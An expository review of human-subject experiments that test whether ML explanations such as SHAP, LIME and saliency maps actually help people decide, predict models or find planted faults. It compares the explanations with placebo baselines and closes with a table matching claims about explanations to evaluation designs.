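People more often need to make a decision with a model's help, such as whether to approve a payment, or judge whether the model is fit to use, than to predict its output. They seldom need to predict the output because they can run the model and see it. In a decision test, researchers compare people who have a model and an explanation with people who have only the model. In a fault-finding test, they check whether explanations help people tell a faulty model from a sound one.

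To test whether explanations help, a study also needs to show users the model's predictions without explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP scores than with their own knowledge. But nobody saw the predictions without the scores, so the predictions could account for the whole gain.

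### Guessing ages and checking labels

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 crowd workers guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. People and models can both do this moderately well but often disagree, so it would help to know when to trust the model. Most groups saw the guesses of the same neural network, and some also saw an accurate, misleading or random saliency map. The accurate maps came from that network and mainly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. The misleading maps came from a second network trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. The random maps highlighted an arbitrary patch near the edge of the picture.

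| What participants saw | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| The photograph only | 10.0 |
| The network's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and an accurate map | 8.0 |
| The guess and a misleading map | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 |
| The guess, from an "AI named Pat" with a picture | 8.0 |

The network's guess improved users' accuracy, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Giving the network a name and a picture worked as well as explaining it accurately. The trial had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between two groups, so a large benefit from the maps is unlikely, though a benefit of a few months remains possible.

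The maps also had no significant effect on how closely people followed the network's guesses, even when they were poor. Participants rated the accurate maps 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random ones 4.71. Some noticed that the random maps missed the face, but accepted the guesses because the ages seemed right.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared heat maps with explanations that showed the three training pictures most similar to the one being classified. Their 320 lay participants saw a picture with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group also saw a placebo, a map of the picture's most eye-catching object made by a separate network without using the classifier.

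| Shown besides the label and confidence | Correct decisions, varied pictures | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

When the pictures showed varied animals and objects, seeing similar training pictures helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM or the placebo did. When the pictures showed dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either similar training pictures or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. Perhaps training pictures of the wrong breed looked enough like the dog in question to make a wrong label convincing.

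Nguyen and colleagues had chosen pictures so that two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of these because of small changes made to fool the classifier. An explanation could have raised people's scores just by making them more suspicious. To estimate performance in ordinary use, the researchers left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs. On varied pictures, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time. People with heat maps were right up to 88.8% of the time, but the placebo map brought a similar gain. On dog breeds, the program beat people with or without heat maps.

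### What a placebo rules out

If people do better with a real explanation than with a placebo explanation that carries no information about the model, the gain can't come from extra attention, the appearance of a justification or clues elsewhere on the screen.

Clues elsewhere on the screen probably affected the results of an experiment in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020). In it, 796 crowd workers saw explanations from two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and were asked to choose the model that would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The Los Angeles model had looked better on data from its own city, but it did worse on the final test, which used New York listings. The task resembles the choice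 between two religion classifiers in the LIME paper, with a placebo group added.

Each worker made ten choices and saw the same kind of explanation each time. The explanations were bar charts of SHAP scores, the weights of a ridge or lasso linear model, or random numbers. Some workers saw listings with 19 features, and others saw listings with eight more, most of them categorical.

| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
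|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, SHAP appears to beat guessing by 19.5 percentage points, but workers given random numbers as a placebo also beat guessing, by 10.2 points. SHAP's advantage over the placebo is 9.3 points with 27 features and only 3.1 with 19. Dinu and colleagues suggest that workers who learned nothing from the charts picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although they were instructed not to rely on it. Always picking that model gives the right answer in five of the ten choices with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which matches the placebo results almost exactly.

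Ridge weights did 13.5 points worse than random numbers in the same setting, so a real explanation can be worse than a meaningless one. This comparison is less clean than the one for SHAP because the ridge and lasso groups were judging linear models as well as seeing a different chart. The listing shown also affected answers more than most other factors, including the kind of explanation, so an experiment with only a few examples could easily favour one method by accident.

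A placebo group can't show whether a real explanation failed because it contained nothing useful for the task or because people couldn't use what it contained.

### Fraud analysts

Crowd workers have little at stake and no training in the task. Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real online orders. A random forest gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The shop's system automatically approves most orders below 500 and rejects those above 617. The analysts decide on most of the rest, and can approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

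*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations seemed to help the same analysts. The score made them faster but less accurate, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. But half the orders in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that analysts normally review. The analysts also couldn't pass doubtful orders on, and the researchers counted every mistake equally.

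Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected all three. They measured mistakes by the money lost, as a share of what the shop could have earned:

regret = (0.8 × value of good orders declined + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) ÷ (4 × value of all good orders)

A good $100 order is worth $400, because the customer is expected to bring in another $300 later. Declining it costs $80 on average, since some customers pay another way and most come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including the lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

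Suppose two analysts review the same ten $100 orders, one of them fraudulent, and each is right about eight. The first approves the fraudulent order and declines one good one, which loses $380 out of a possible $3,600, a regret of 10.6%. The second catches the fraud but declines two good orders, which loses $160, a regret of 4.4%.

The analysts judged 500 orders in each of seven conditions. LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) and TreeInterpreter each listed the six features with the largest scores. One placebo listed random features, and another listed obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

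| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

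The risk score made the analysts faster, partly because they passed on fewer orders. None of the explanations significantly reduced regret or improved accuracy, and taken together they slowed the analysts down. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret, though neither difference was significant. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because approving every order would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Approving every order would also produce a regret of about 13% if fraudulent and good orders had the same average value.

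The analysts felt more confident in their decisions with real explanations. They reported being sure 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. They recognised that the placebos were poor and reported less confidence with them, but their decisions were no worse.

Three analysts are too few to support many conclusions about the profession. All three also saw the conditions in the same sequence, with the plain order details first and the placebos last. By the time they reached the placebos, they had practised on thousands of orders and may have learned to ignore the explanations, so the placebos may look better than they would have at the start. Even so, the reversal of the earlier result shows that the choice of data and measure can change what a study finds.

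*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a similar failure. Participants matched documents in a simplified version of the task conference organisers face when matching papers to reviewers. Standard explanations highlighted words that influenced the matching model. Most participants found the highlights helpful but made significantly worse decisions with them. Participants did better when the researchers highlighted similar passages in the two documents, which did not explain the model but gave them the information they needed to decide.

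### Predicting a model but missing its errors

A feature-removal study can succeed even if users don't understand the model. Conversely, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that some participants were better at predicting the model's output but no better at using it, and that seeing how the model worked made people worse at catching certain errors.

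Across four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. The researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded predictions and only the presentation differed between groups.

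In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, and those who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst. But people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

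The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it badly because it adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the rest of the country.

In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, there was no such difference. Participants had estimated every price before they saw the model, so they had already looked at each apartment. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the weights had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the weights, but with it there was no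 significant difference.

The weights therefore don't always make people worse at catching errors, and a simple warning may be enough to prevent this harm. Understanding the model can't be the only cause, since the harm also affected people who saw eight weights and couldn't predict the model well. But the experiments show that a good score on a prediction test doesn't guarantee better decisions. Similarly, Dinu and colleagues found that showing fewer features made no clear difference to how often workers chose the better model.

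### Planted faults

To test whether people can find faults, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds in image classifiers:

- A spurious background: every bird in the training pictures appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest.
- Wrong labels: 10% of the training pictures had the wrong label.
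- Damaged weights: random numbers replaced some of what the network had learned.
- Unfamiliar inputs: the test pictures were of a kind absent from the training data.

They first compared the attributions without human participants. Maps for the classifier with the spurious background highlighted the background, so they contained evidence of the fault. Maps for a wrongly labelled training picture looked much like those for the same picture with the correct label, so they would be little help in finding the mistake.

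Then 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the classifier's predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. Each of three attribution methods has its own column:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
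| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are median ratings. Participants firmly rejected the classifiers with wrong training labels, damaged weights or unfamiliar inputs, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps revealed the spurious background better than the other faults, and most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected. Yet participants were less sure about this classifier, and some still recommended it.

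Everyone saw the maps, so the study can't show how much worse the testers would have done without them. Many people can also recognise a wrongly named dog, so they might pay more attention to the maps in a task where they can't check the answers. But they would then know less about which parts of the picture should matter.

A spurious background is easy to see on an attribution map if someone is looking for it. The negative result that Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 for unknown signals covered attribution maps, scores for human-named concepts, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* reaches its more favourable conclusion by comparing explanations of models that learned a spurious signal with explanations of models that did not. Someone checking a single model before using it would usually have no version without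 the spurious signal to compare it with.

### Three tasks for the same explanations

If an explanation method is good in general, it should do well at several tasks. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested seven methods and two random baselines on three tasks each:

1. Participants saw the words or phrases behind two classifiers' predictions for the same text and chose the more reasonable classifier. One of the two was clearly less accurate.
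2. They saw only the evidence for a confident prediction and guessed which class it supported.
3. They saw the evidence for and against an uncertain prediction, along with the prediction itself, and guessed the true class without reading the text.

A group of 367 crowd workers judged Amazon reviews, and 121 people with relevant degrees or postgraduate training judged abstracts of scientific papers. Confident answers scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and unsure answers scored 0.5 or −0.5. The table gives average scores for LIME, randomly chosen words and whichever method did best.

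| Task | Texts | Random words | LIME | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better classifier | Reviews | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| | Abstracts | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Guess the predicted class | Reviews | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.69 (LIME) |
| | Abstracts | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.70 (LIME) |
| Correct uncertain predictions | Reviews | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| | Abstracts | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

LIME was the best method for showing which class a prediction favoured, but it was no better than random words at helping people correct uncertain predictions. For reviews, no method was significantly better than random words at exposing the worse classifier, which had trained for too short a time and had no obvious fault like the header words in the religion experiment. For abstracts, the worse classifier had learned from a few narrow topics, and some methods helped people recognise it when both classifiers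 were right.

The third task also shows how strongly people follow a prediction. With LIME's words for reviews, participants averaged 0.50 when the classifier was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. With random words, the averages were 0.53 and −0.43. Random words had almost the same effect, so the prediction on the screen probably produced most of this pattern.

In the first task, when the highlights made about equal sense, participants tended to prefer the classifier with more highlighted text. Some also judged a classifier worse for highlighting a phrase that ran across two sentences. Researchers who compare methods that highlight different amounts of text may therefore partly measure these preferences.

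### Simulated users that learn the task

Tests on people are too expensive to try every explanation method on every fault. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose narrowing the choice with an algorithm that learns to do the user's task. The simulated users in the LIME paper followed a fixed rule that the researchers had written. This algorithm has to find its own rule from examples:

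1. The researchers make many versions of a dataset, some with a particular fault and some without, and train a model on each.
2. For each model, they collect what a user would see, such as 1,000 records with the model's predictions and explanations.
3. They train the algorithm to tell from this information whether the model has the fault.
4. They test it on models it hasn't seen. High accuracy means that the explanations contain a usable sign of the fault.

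One of the faults was a redundant feature, a second column that repeats information from the first. A model can then divide its reliance between the two columns, and neither looks as important as the information really is. "Posting" and "Host" in the religion classifier are a similar pair. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the fault by changing the share of records in which the two columns matched:

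| Explanation | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 74.7% | 78.3% | 87.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| LIME | 56.7% | 57.3% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 55.3% |
| Predictions only | 57.6% | 56.6% | 53.7% | 55.2% | 58.8% |

With SHAP, the algorithm became more accurate as the fault grew stronger. With LIME, its accuracy stayed near chance, about the same as with no explanation. SHAP is therefore the better first choice for a researcher who can afford only one human experiment on this fault. Chen and colleagues did not test people on redundant features, so it is unclear whether people would notice the sign the algorithm found.

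They did test people on another fault, in which someone had filled in missing ages with the average age. Each group had 20 crowd workers, who saw charts of 1,000 records.

| Explanation | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Generalised additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read its explanation directly from the model. The algorithm ranked the four conditions in nearly the same order as people did, but people were far less accurate. The comparison also helped with the experiment's design. Given a single record and its SHAP scores, the algorithm was right only 63.2% of the time, so people would have had almost no chance of finding this fault from one explanation at a time.

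The algorithm is always trained on labelled examples of the fault it looks for, and the crowd workers had 15 practice questions with feedback. Neither result shows that an explanation would alert someone to a fault they had never thought of. If the algorithm fails, the explanation probably isn't worth testing on people for that fault, but success shows only that the explanation contains the relevant information.

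*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applies the same approach to fraud detection. Given the explanations without the order details, the algorithm did better with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter than with LIME. LIME named the same feature for many different orders, which would make it less useful for telling fraudulent orders from good ones. According to Chen and Talwalkar, neither the simulations nor the analysts' results showed a benefit from explanations.

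*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated users to predict which properties of an explanation matter for a task, then tests the predictions on real people. Faithfulness mattered for predicting a model's output and for checking whether it had used a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision. Robustness, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, mattered more for predicting how the output would change with the input. The value of a short explanation depended on how much effort the user could put in. An explanation designed for one of these tasks may therefore work poorly for another.

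### Matching tests to claims

Hase and Shen complain that researchers have no shared understanding of which evaluation answers which question, and so often choose among the many available tests without a clear reason. The table below matches each of five common claims about explanations to a test and the comparison that test needs.

| Claim: the explanation helps people … | What participants do | What researchers measure | Comparison group |
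|---|---|---|---|
| remove faults they can recognise | Mark features for deletion | The changed model's accuracy on a shifted test set | People who mark features on a plain list or a placebo explanation |
| predict the model | Predict its output for new or altered inputs | Correct predictions, with equal numbers of items the model gets right and wrong | People who studied the same examples and outputs without explanations |
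| change the model's output | Edit new inputs after the explanations have gone | How often the output changes | People who practised editing without explanations |
| make better decisions | Do the real task with the model's help | The cost of their mistakes and the time they take | People who see only the model's predictions, and people who see a placebo |
| find unknown faults | Judge faulty and sound models with no hint about the fault | How often they reject the faulty models and accept the sound ones | People who see only the models' predictions, and people who see a placebo |
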